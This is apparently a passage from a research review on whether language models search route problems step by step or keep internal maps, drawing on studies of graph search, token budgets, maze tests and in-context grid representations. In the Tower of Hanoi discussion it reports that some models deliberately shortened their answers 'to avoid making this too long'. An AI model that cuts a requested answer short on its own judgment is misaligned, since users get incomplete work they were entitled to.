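Several of the results don't fit the obvious explanation for these limits, which is that a longer branch needs more layers than the model has.

Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on five-step problems with four or five branches, but no better than guessing with two, three or ten. If five steps had been too many for its layers, it should have failed with four branches too. GPT-4o had a similar gap, failing at five steps with four branches but succeeding with all other numbers of branches. The small transformer still could not learn four-step problems when the researchers gave it 16 or 32 layers instead of 8.

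Models could also solve longer problems than they could learn from directly. No language model did better than guessing after training on six-, seven- or eight-step problems, but models trained on five-step problems did better than guessing when tested on longer branches. Xu and colleagues put the limit at eight steps, though one passage in their paper implies nine for GPT-4o. The models therefore had enough layers for six steps, but they couldn't discover the method when they received credit only for a correct final answer.

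On the longer branches, many of their wrong answers were places further along the correct branch, whereas a model that was guessing would usually name one of the places next to the start. For Qwen 2.5-7B, places further along the correct branch made up 95 percent of errors. It appears to have traced the route back from the goal and run out of steps before reaching the start. The small transformer's attention showed a similar pattern. On problems with three or more branches that it had learned to solve, it attended mainly to the links between the goal and the start. With four or five branches, its attention moved back from the goal through successive layers.

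Writing out the steps removed the difficulty. The researchers trained all four Qwen models to start at the goal and write each place on the way back, ending with the first place after the start. After about 20 training updates, the models solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, almost perfectly. The prompts used the same kind of links as before. Only the room for written steps and the training on them had changed.

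In another experiment, the small transformer first learned to write these steps, and the researchers then gradually removed them from its training answers. Afterward it could solve six-step problems directly, up from three steps before, but only with two branches. With three or more branches, it still could not solve problems longer than three steps.

### How far a forward pass can look

A forward pass can cover more than one link per layer. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found this faster method in small transformers they had trained to search. Each model was given a network of places joined by one-way links and had to name the next place on a route from the start to the goal.

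They measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps a model has to search to tell the right direction from the wrong ones. Look-ahead is the length of the correct route or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. If every wrong branch ends after two steps, the model can rule them all out by looking two steps ahead, however far away the goal is.

Most randomly generated networks need a look-ahead of only one or two. A model trained on them did badly on longer look-aheads, even ones that sometimes appeared in training, such as five. The researchers therefore built a training set with no useful shortcuts, in which every look-ahead from 1 to 20 was equally common. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on new networks of up to 41 places. Another model, trained on look-aheads of up to 12, could also manage 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

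To find out how the successful models worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and inputs and traced the effects on the answer. They concluded that the models search from every place at once. Suppose one-way streets lead from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. At first, the vector for each place records only the next place. In the next layer, the model copies information from 2's vector into 1's, so 1's vector now records that 3 is reachable. In the same layer, it copies from 4's vector into 3's, so 3's vector records that 5 is reachable. One layer later, it copies from 3's vector into 1's, which then records that 5 is reachable too. Two rounds of copying have covered four streets, and a third could cover eight.

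The researchers call this path merging. They found it in at least 92 percent of examples in every group they tested for the model trained on the full balanced set, compared with at most 5 percent for an untrained model. The trained model did not always merge the largest sets available, so its reach did not double with every layer.

Two theoretical results show how far this kind of method could go. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that for any k ≥ 3, some transformer with k layers can carry out a written depth-first search while looking 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before each move. In this design, the first layer records the links and the second gathers each place's neighbours. Each later layer doubles the distance covered, except the last, which chooses the move. Three layers can look 2 steps ahead, five can look 5, and eight can look 33.

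*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two places are connected if no two connected places are more than 3^L steps apart. With eight layers, that is 6,561 steps.

Like the theorems about written reasoning, both proofs show only that suitable weights exist. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a transformer can learn depth-first search through training, but only for a two-layer transformer with its first layer fixed in advance and carefully chosen training data. Their look-ahead design lets every token attend to all the others, including later ones, while tokens in a language model can attend only to earlier ones. They suggest that large trained models probably search more approximately.

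Even so, Xu's small transformer learned to look only three steps ahead, although its eight layers would be enough for 33 in Ma and Sojoudi's design. Saparov's reached 20 with six layers. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training problems. Saparov's model was trained on short problems alongside long ones and could extend a method that already worked, while Xu's had to discover the whole method at once. In a related result, Ye and colleagues' model learned the proper method when most of its training graphs were small enough for its number of layers, but graphs that were too large led it to use a rule of thumb based on how many links each place had.

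This explanation is plausible, but Saparov's model also trained on thousands of times as many different examples, and its tokens could attend in both directions. The comparison suggests that three steps is not the limit for a small transformer, but the mix of problems may not be the only reason.

Training also had limits in Saparov's experiments. As the networks to be searched grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and making the models larger did not help. Letting the models write out a depth-first search made the task easier, so that three layers were enough, but they still had trouble with bigger networks. The researchers took these results as a sign that greater scale would not give transformers robust search abilities. However, their largest model had about 60 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's language models, which search large text grids successfully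 when they can write out their reasoning.

### What a direct answer leaves open

Suppose a model with its hidden reasoning off reads the street list for the eight-place town and correctly names the first step for every pair of places. It cannot have used a written search, but it may have searched inside its forward passes, starting again for each question. No two places in the town are more than four steps apart, and GPT-5.4 solved four-step star graphs almost perfectly when it had examples. If GPT-5.4 does as well on networks with loops, it could answer every question about the town without keeping a map from one question to the next.

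Path merging makes latent search harder to distinguish from an internal map. Once the vector for each place records what can be reached from it, those vectors could in principle help answer many questions. Whether they do may depend on the order of the prompt. If the street list comes before the question, whatever an ordinary language model works out while reading the list cannot depend on the start and goal, so it would be available for any question about the town. If the question comes first, what the model works out from the list can depend on E. Comparing the two orders would help show whether the model prepares a general record or searches for one goal.

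A model might not need to search for a path on a regular grid. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers learned to judge almost perfectly whether a path joined two points on a grid, but struggled when the graph consisted of separate chains. The suggested reason is that a grid fits easily into a few dimensions, so a model can give each point a position and work out the answer from the positions. A correct direct answer about a grid could therefore come from this kind of internal layout or from a latent search. Star graphs with random labels offer no ready-made layout.

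Direct answers are more informative when the prompt names a real town without describing its streets, because the model then has no description to search. A correct answer could still be a route the model memorized, unless the researcher asks about many pairs of places that are unlikely to appear together in any text.

Failure is just as easy to misread, because a model with a complete and accurate internal graph still has to trace a route through it, and the route may be too long to trace before the first token of the answer. The Qwen models had every link they needed in the prompt, yet they failed at six-step problems without written reasoning and solved 20-step problems with it. A model with a complete and accurate map of a city's underground network could fail in the same way on a journey of 15 stops. Even the smallest mazes in Li and Zhu's experiment took at least eight steps from corner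 to corner, so low scores on direct answers would reveal little about whether the models had a map, even if the scoring method were perfect.

Breaking down the results by distance, rather than averaging across all distances, would help to separate the two kinds of failure. If a model's map is missing connections, the model should get some questions about neighbouring places wrong. If the map is sound but the model cannot trace it far enough, it should get the short questions right and make more errors as the distance increases. GPT-5.4's average skill without examples followed the second pattern, falling from 0.96 at three steps to 0.86 at four, 0.46 at five and 0.19 at six. All the links were in its prompt, so the decline came from difficulty using them.

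## What limiting the number of reasoning tokens shows

A model that finds routes by searching the text should need more tokens when it has more places to examine, while one that reads directions off an internal layout should need few tokens beyond the answer itself. Researchers can look for this difference by setting a token budget, a limit on how much reasoning the model may write, and raising it step by step from zero, where the model answers directly.

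### The predicted curves

In the written search from A to E, the model expanded five places (A, B, H, C and F) before it found E. If each expansion takes about 15 tokens, the search takes about 75 tokens, and a model limited to 60 has to answer before it expands F.

The town's 28 pairs make 56 questions if each pair counts in both directions. A breadth-first search that takes neighbours in alphabetical order needs one expansion for 18 of the questions, two for 12, three for 9, four for 8, five for 6 and six for 3. The table gives the share of questions for which each method would find a shortest route, ignoring lucky guesses.

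| Method | 15 tokens | 30 tokens | 60 tokens | 90 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored routes for half the pairs | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Search over the text, in writing | 32% | 54% | 84% | 100% |
| Internal graph, traced in writing | 32% | 54% | 84% | 100% |
| Internal graph, traced inside forward passes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Internal layout with a list of streets | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

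The last row is for a model that always moves to the neighbour nearest the goal in a straight line and picks at random when two are equally near. This rule fails on some routes that need the street B-F. From A to F, for example, the model would choose H, which is nearer to F than B is, and take three steps instead of two.

If accuracy rises with the token limit, this suggests that the model is searching in writing, through either the description or an internal graph. If accuracy stays flat, the model could be using an internal map or searching without writing out the steps. A correct direct answer is ambiguous in the same way. Limiting the tokens shows how much of the work the model does in writing, but a separate test is needed to show whether it keeps anything for the next question.

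### The same route with more places to examine

Longer routes take more tokens to write down, whatever the method, so a better test keeps the route the same and changes how much there is to search. Suppose a larger town has seven places in a row, with the start at one end and the goal at the other, six streets away. A breadth-first search expands six places. Now add five dead-end streets to each of the seven places, making 42 places in all. The route is still six streets long, but the search has to expand between 26 and 31 places, depending on the order it takes them in. Working backwards from the goal doesn't help, because there are dead ends near the goal too. A model with a layout can ignore the dead ends, as long as none is nearer to the goal than the next place on the route.

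The extra streets also make the description longer, and a model might write more for that reason alone. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between the length of a problem and the time people spent on it, so the researchers controlled for length before comparing people with models. To control for length in the larger town, the comparison version could join the 35 extra places in a separate ring that no street connects to the route. Both versions would then have 42 places, 41 streets and the same answer, but the search would expand only six places in the version with the ring.

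Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, prove something close to this prediction. Their idealised model produces each token using only a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and a fixed number of earlier tokens. To decide whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets, the number of reasoning tokens it needs must grow at least in proportion to the number of streets. If every place has only one exit, there is nothing to search, and one token per step is enough however many other places the text describes.

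The proof assumes that a model carries forward only a fixed-size summary of the description, which cannot hold every street once the network is large enough. It therefore applies only to models without a complete internal map. It gives the minimum number of reasoning tokens these models need, but it cannot show that a real model lacks such a map.

In the experiments, GPT-5.2 had to say whether a route existed in networks of 5 to 101 places, with up to three times as many streets as places. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in line with the size of the network. The routes probably lengthened much less, because the streets were mostly random and created shortcuts. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 was using its written reasoning to search the network.

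Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, looked for the length of reasoning at which models were most accurate. Across 11 models, this length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps in a problem but only 0.23 with the number of possible states. The weaker correlation need not contradict the prediction about dead ends. Many of the problems supplied each step, for example as a list of turns to follow on a grid, so a bigger grid didn't give the model more to search.

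### Ways of setting a budget

The most direct way to limit the number of reasoning tokens is to cut the reasoning off. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called budget forcing. When the model reaches the limit, a program inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. The program can also lengthen the reasoning by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait".

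They tried this on a 32-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked problems. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, adding "Wait" raised the score from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of two problems. The improvement levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that the rise in accuracy with more reasoning tokens under this method comes largely from cutting reasoning short, not from lengthening it.

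Cutting a model's reasoning short can make it less accurate than if it hadn't reasoned. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the model's scores on MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images: 68.9 percent without reasoning, 61.6 percent with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and 76.0 percent with 16,000. A model with a good internal map could show the same drop if it habitually wrote out a search and the token limit stopped it partway. Low accuracy on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the search.

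Researchers can also ask a model to be brief, which lets it plan a shorter solution. Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to solve each problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. With 50 or 100 words, it recovered only part of the accuracy it had lost without reasoning, but with 200 words its answers were nearly perfect on networks of 101 places. However, a model may not follow a requested limit, whereas budget forcing enforces one.

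Some companies also set a minimum budget. When Tomlinson and colleagues ran their tests, it was 128 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1,024 for the Claude models. At 15 tokens per expansion, 128 tokens would be enough for eight expansions, and no question about the eight-place town needs more than six. The budget couldn't be set low enough to show where the methods differ, so testing these models would require a larger town.

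### Reasoning effort in mazes

Many companies offer effort settings such as "low" and "medium" instead of a fixed number of tokens. Rodríguez Salgado varied this setting in the experiment with pictures of mazes. The token counts below include the answer and are averages over all 100 mazes.

| Model | Effort | Mazes solved | Tokens per maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 12 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 85 | 1,450 |
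| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 91 | 2,650 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 15 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 92 | 1,010 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 96 | 2,090 |

With no reasoning tokens, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both solved all eight mazes that had a straight path and few or no walls. In a group of 15 mazes where a quarter of the cells were walls, GPT-5.4 solved one and GPT-5.5 solved two. The models apparently had information about where the goal was but could not find a way around the walls without writing out their reasoning. A model with an internal map but no way to search it would produce the same pattern.

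GPT-5.5 at medium effort, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, solved only 4 of 10 harder mazes of 20 by 20 cells. It ran out of tokens on two of the six it failed. On three others it gave a wrong route of the right length, and on the last it said that no route existed. These results only partly support Rodríguez Salgado's reading of the low score as direct evidence that the token limit was stopping the search. GPT-5.5 also solved a maze with a 37-step route but ran out of tokens on one with a 32-step route, so the length of the route was a poor guide to how many tokens the search needed.

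### Long reasoning without much search

Researchers can also set no limit and count the tokens a model uses. This avoids interrupting the model, but models differ greatly in how much they write. Rodríguez Salgado reports that Gemini 3 Flash used 14 times as many tokens per solved maze as GPT-5.5 at low effort. The gap is that large partly because Gemini solved fewer mazes. It used about eight times as many tokens per maze attempted.

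*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) describes a more extreme case in mazes with switches. The Kimi and Qwen models used over 20 times as many tokens as Claude for each new tile they discovered. They explored more of the maze than Claude, but each solved one maze while Claude solved four. According to the study, the models had difficulty working out what a switch did, and extra tokens did little to help.

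Even within one model, the number of tokens written may not match the amount of search. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on A* traces from Wilson mazes, then gave it 100 grids with no walls. It found a valid route on only five, and on some of the easiest grids it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

Valmeekam and colleagues measured how closely the length of such traces matched the length of a real A* search. On new Wilson mazes, the ordinary correlation was only 0.40, probably because a few traces were very long, but the rank correlation was 0.98, so the traces were in almost exactly the right order of length. On Searchformer-style mazes, which were unfamiliar, both correlations were 0.02, so token counts that track search very well on familiar problems can be useless for measuring it on other kinds.

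A token count that stays flat as puzzles get harder is not evidence of an internal map if the answers are wrong. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, discuss puzzles in which a path through a grid must obey several rules. In an earlier evaluation, people spent up to 13 times longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones, while models used barely any more tokens. But people solved 98 percent of the puzzles and the best model solved about 16 percent, so the flat token count does not show that models found the harder paths efficiently.

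### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that reasoning models wrote less when puzzles became very hard. They tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

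Each puzzle is a route problem in which the arrangements are places and the legal moves are streets. As the puzzles grew, the models used more tokens, until their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point they began to use fewer, although most were far below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how models' reasoning scales.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to the design of the tests. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, the answer for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and the one for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed. Models also sometimes shortened their answers on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", which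 an automatic checker would count as a failure. The River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so models were bound to fail at those sizes.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, which appears in many programming textbooks, but not that they could carry it out for thousands of moves.

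Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and a revised version of the Apple paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The argument about length is weaker, since the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, when the answer needs only about 2,500 tokens. In a revised reply, Lawsen accepts that this is well below the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway. But cutting an answer short doesn't explain a wrong move within it, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around the 40th.

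In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat that held three, which leaves very few ways across, and the model used the most tokens on these. Token use in River Crossing therefore rose with the difficulty of finding a route rather than with its length.

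They also found that total token counts can mislead. A trial ended when the model made a mistake, so an early mistake gave a low total however hard the puzzle was. Tokens per request are a fairer measure, but they also fell on the largest puzzles. When two copies of the model took turns, they kept using many tokens while moving disks back and forth without progress.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found that token use also fell as the look-ahead increased in questions about whether places in a network were connected. The fall also occurs in newer models. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts averaged 101,700 tokens at the easiest level of mathematics problems and 73,900 at the hardest.

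From token counts alone, a researcher might conclude that a model stopped searching because it had found a method that needs fewer tokens, when it had stopped without solving the problem. Counting tokens only for correct answers avoids this mistake but introduces a milder one, because the hard questions a model gets right may be those on which its search happened to start in the right direction.

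### Distance and time in people

People using a remembered map can also take longer over greater distances. In 1978, the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had participants memorise a drawing of an island with seven landmarks. The participants then pictured the island, focused on one landmark, and imagined a black speck moving to another. The time they took to report that the speck had arrived increased almost linearly with the distance between the landmarks. Kosslyn saw this as evidence that mental images preserve distances as a picture does. Zenon Pylyshyn objected that people know longer journeys take more time and might reproduce that delay whatever form their memory took.

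When people judge from memory which of two distances is greater, they are usually faster if the distances are very different. So people with a map-like memory can be slow to scan a long distance but quick to compare it with a short one.

A language model with an internal map might also write down each place it passes on the way to the goal, and so use more tokens for longer routes. Using more tokens for longer routes is therefore not by itself evidence against a map. Adding dead ends is a better test, because it gives a search more places to examine without changing the distance from start to goal.

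## Whether knowledge of a place is reused across questions

A reusable internal map saves little work on a single question, since the model has to build it first. It saves more on later questions about the same place, so a test for reuse needs at least two questions.

Correct answers to the later questions are weak evidence that the model has an internal map. While the street list for the eight-place town stays in the context, the model could answer all 56 questions about the town correctly by doing a separate search for each one.

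### Counting the cost

The number of tokens a model uses is better evidence of whether it reuses what it knows about a place. If it searches afresh for each question and each search takes s tokens, k questions take k × s tokens. If it spends b tokens building a map and r tokens reading each answer from it, k questions take b + k × r tokens. Building the map uses fewer tokens in total once k is greater than b / (s − r).

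The table uses invented figures: s = 120, b = 200 and r = 10.

| Questions about the same town | Fresh search each time | Map built once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 tokens | 210 tokens |
| 2 | 240 | 220 |
| 5 | 600 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 300 |

With a map, the first answer takes 210 tokens and each later one takes 10, whereas a fresh search takes 120 every time. The clearest sign of reuse is therefore a drop in tokens per answer after the first question. With these figures, the map takes fewer tokens in total from the second question onward. If it took 2,000 tokens to build, it would not save tokens until the 19th question, so a test with only a few questions could miss a model that builds maps only when they save tokens.

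A drop could also have other causes. Models may write less as a conversation goes on, whatever the subject. To check for this, a researcher could run a second conversation in which every question is about a different town. The drop would suggest reuse only if it were bigger in the one-town conversation than in the second one.

The model might also answer later questions by rereading its earlier reasoning. The written search from A to E recorded which place led to each of the other seven, so it contains the shortest routes from A to all of them. If the model is next asked for the route from A to D, it can look back and find that D was reached from C, C from B, and B from A. It would then be reusing written text rather than an internal map. Follow-up questions should therefore start from other places, or the researcher should first delete the earlier reasoning and answers.

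Finding an internal map that a model builds while reading the street list takes tests other than counting the tokens it writes for each answer. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions, so anything it carries from one question to the next has to be in the context, either as text or as the vectors it computed for that text. A model writes no tokens to form a map while reading, so its first answer would need as few as its tenth. Latent search, in which the model searches without writing out the steps, would give the same low, flat count.

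### Harder tests

In one such test, a researcher could let the model read the street list and then an unrelated paragraph, and block attention to the list before asking the question. If the model still finds routes between many pairs of places, the vectors for the later paragraph must contain the connections, and the model can't be searching the original text. Failure would show much less, because the model might have kept its map in the vectors for the list itself, and the block would then remove both the map and the description.

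Reversing a pair is a simpler test. After asking for the route from A to E, the researcher asks for the route from E to A. In the original town, the model could write the first answer backwards. If the street B-F is one-way from B to F, the route from A to E is still A-B-F-E, but the shortest way back takes four steps, through either D or G. A model that returns E-F-B-A has reversed a stored route without checking the streets.

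Changing the kind of question also makes copying harder. If the description gives the length and compass direction of every street, the researcher can ask for several routes and then for the straight-line direction from C to H. A model without an internal layout has to add up the directions along a route, which should take more work for places that are farther apart.

Researchers can also check whether all the answers fit a single map, as they have done with a model trained on taxi rides. If a model puts B one step from A and E two steps from B, an answer that puts E four steps from A doesn't fit the same map. Accurate searches of the same list will always agree, so this check is most useful when some answers are wrong. A model whose internal graph lacked the street B-F would give routes too long for the seven pairs that depend on it and for no others. Random slips in separate searches would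 not produce this pattern. A model that searches the list could still miss the same street every time, perhaps because it came last, so researchers should repeat the test with the streets in a different order.

### The same question twice

Li, Zhu and colleagues tested for reuse with the four models and the connection lists from their maze experiment. Each prompt contained a maze and four questions about it, with the fourth identical to the first. A typical question was whether one cell was closer to a second cell than to a third, measured along the maze's paths.

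The researchers compared the two explanations using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. A score of 1 means the texts match. They also used another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to score from 0 to 100 how much of the first answer's reasoning was present in the repeated answer. The table gives the results for 5 by 5 mazes.

| Model | Word overlap | Judge's score | Correct the first time | Correct when repeated |
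|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 97 | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 | 93 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 86 | 50% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.27 | 87 | 50% | 84% |

Li, Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models largely treated the questions as independent and did not build up knowledge of the maze, but their data only partly support this.

Gemini's accuracy is better evidence than its written explanations that it did the work again when a question was repeated. On 7 by 7 mazes, it was right 78 percent of the time at first and 92 percent the second time, so it must have changed its answer on at least seven of the 50 mazes. It wrote out a full breadth-first search both times, but a model that copied its first explanation word for word would also have a high overlap score.

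Claude is a counterexample to the general conclusion. The paper reports that Claude used phrases such as "From my previous analysis" and reused distances it had already calculated. Its accuracy was the same on the repeated question as on the first at all five maze sizes, as one would expect if it was repeating its earlier answers. But it was right about half the time, no better than guessing, so it was reusing its answers without having an accurate map of the maze.

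DeepSeek's results also suggest reuse, although it wrote very little the second time. The prompt told the models to write "True" or "False" and then explain, so a model with no hidden reasoning had to answer before working out the distances. When the question was repeated, DeepSeek's first explanation was already in the context, and it could give the answer that the explanation supported. This would explain why its accuracy rose from 50 to 84 percent. Practice is a less likely explanation, because its accuracy on the two new questions in between stayed within 44 to 60 percent at every size.

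The judge's score measures how much of the earlier reasoning appears in the later answer, so it doesn't distinguish reusing that reasoning from recalculating it. A model that recalculated everything in the same words would score 100. A model that wrote only "same as question 1" might score close to zero, even though it reused all its earlier work.

### From the corners to the centre

In a second task, the researchers tested whether models could combine earlier results. They labelled the top corners of each maze A and B, the bottom corners C and D, and the centre M. They asked whether A was closer to M than to B, whether D was closer to M than to C, and finally whether B was closer to C than to M. They told the models in the prompt that solving one question might help with another.

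Averaged over the five maze sizes, Gemini answered 80.8 percent of the final questions correctly, 2.6 percentage points above its average for the two earlier questions. Claude scored 1.6 points higher on the final question, while GPT-5-mini scored 2.2 points lower and DeepSeek 2.4 points lower. With 250 mazes per model, chance could easily produce differences this small. The judge's scores showed little sign of reuse, with averages between 0 and 23.4. Some of Gemini's responses, though, referred to a distance as already found in an earlier search.

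The task was poorly suited to showing reuse, because the last question requires two new distances, B-C and B-M. The first two questions require only A-M, A-B, D-M and D-C, so even a model with a perfect internal graph would still have to trace two more routes. The last question may also be easy to guess. In a 5 by 5 maze, B is at least eight steps from C and could be as few as four from M, so "False" is probably right more than half the time.

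GPT-5-mini answered each question correctly at least 92 percent of the time on 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 mazes, but only 4 percent of the time on 9 by 9 mazes, where random guessing would have scored about 50 percent. The word overlap at 9 by 9 was 0.99, which is consistent with the model repeating the same failed reply. Most of its replies at that size probably contained no usable answer, so the scores there can't be used to judge what it knew about the mazes.

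### A grid learned from a walk

Li, Zhu and colleagues could only examine what the models wrote. Other researchers have looked for maps in the vectors that models compute while reading. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting series of words without mentioning the grid. The model had to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the last word counted as correct.

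At several stages of the walk, the researchers averaged the vectors for each word over the previous 50 tokens. They then plotted the averages in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. After enough of the walk, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid, and when the words were arranged in a ring instead, the points formed a ring.

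To measure the change, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A(i,j) × ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the average vector for word i, and A(i,j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly, which the researchers took as a sign that the model learned the structure first and then used it.

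The result was more complicated for the days of the week, which models already represent in a circle, in calendar order. When Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in a different order, the calendar circle remained in the two main directions of variation, and the new ring appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model still followed the new order in its predictions.

The model can make these predictions without a map, because every two consecutive words in the walk are linked in the grid. A model that has read "apple bird" can predict "bird" the next time it reaches "apple". *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts article by Andy Arditi, attributes most of the model's success to this kind of copying. The copying depends on two kinds of attention head, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. Previous-token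 heads add information about the preceding word to each word's vector. Induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text.

Arditi switched off some of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40 but the words still formed a grid, so the grid alone was not enough for good predictions. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, accuracy fell to about 0.30 and the grid broke up. Switching off 32 other heads at random left accuracy at about 0.85.

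The grid may instead be a by-product of previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding word to each word's vector. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so this makes the vectors of neighbouring words more alike. Arditi reproduced the effect without a language model by giving each word a random vector and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of this produced a clear grid. This account does not explain why the grid in the real model appears only after a long stretch of the walk, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

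Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses some information about the overall structure as well as copying. They gave the model walks on a grid and on a ring, and calculated the average difference between the vectors it produced for each. When they added this difference to the model's vectors during new ring walks, its predictions moved about 45 percent of the way towards those for the grid. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

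They also copied the vector for the last word of a grid walk into a ring walk that ended with the same word. In the late layers, this switched the predictions almost completely. That result is less informative because by then the vector may already contain the next word the model has copied from the grid walk.

### Using the grid for something else

If the model has a reusable map of the grid, it should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation deployable for a task if it plays a causal part in the model's response, and inert if an observer can decode it but the model doesn't use it. A representation can be deployable for one task and inert for another. It is flexibly deployable, as a reusable map must be, if the model can use it for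 tasks unlike the one that produced it.

They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. As in Park's experiment, the models' vectors came to reflect the structure of the grid or line.

The researchers first changed only when the model had to predict the next word. In the immediate version, the model's reply began with the walk, and the model continued it. In the delayed version, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens came between its last word and the model's answer. The models did well in the immediate version but poorly in the delayed one, even with longer walks. Their vectors reflected the structure equally well in both versions.

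This is strong evidence that a clear grid in the vectors is not enough, and it fits Arditi's account. In the immediate version, the last token is the current word, so an induction head can look for earlier uses of it. In the delayed version, the last token is a formatting mark, so the model first has to find the earlier word to continue from.

In a second experiment, the prompt followed the walk with pairs of words that fit an unstated rule, such as moving two places down the grid. The model had to apply the rule to another word. For the two-place rule, it couldn't copy the answer from a link in the walk, because words two places apart never appear next to each other. On the 4 by 4 grid, the models got about 40 percent right, both for moving two places down and for moving one.

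Those scores are close to what guessing would produce. For the one-place rule, choosing a random neighbour of the word would be right 33.3 percent of the time. For the two-place rule, the grid's 16 words form only eight pairs, with each word in one pair. The prompt gave six of these pairs as examples and asked about a word from another, which left three unused words. A model that avoided the words already in the prompt and picked at random from the remaining words would also be right a third of the time.

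Some models got more than 75 percent right on the 4 by 4 grid when the prompt listed every word with its coordinates, so learning the rule was not their only difficulty. The vectors for the same words also reflected the grid less clearly in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues concluded that the models largely failed to use the representations for the new task.

The test with coordinates does not rule out that the models started to use the grid but could not finish the work in their forward passes. A model given coordinates can find the answer by adding two to a number and looking up the result. With only the walk, it has to work out where the words are relative to one another and which direction the examples follow, without written reasoning.

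### Reasoning models on the same grids

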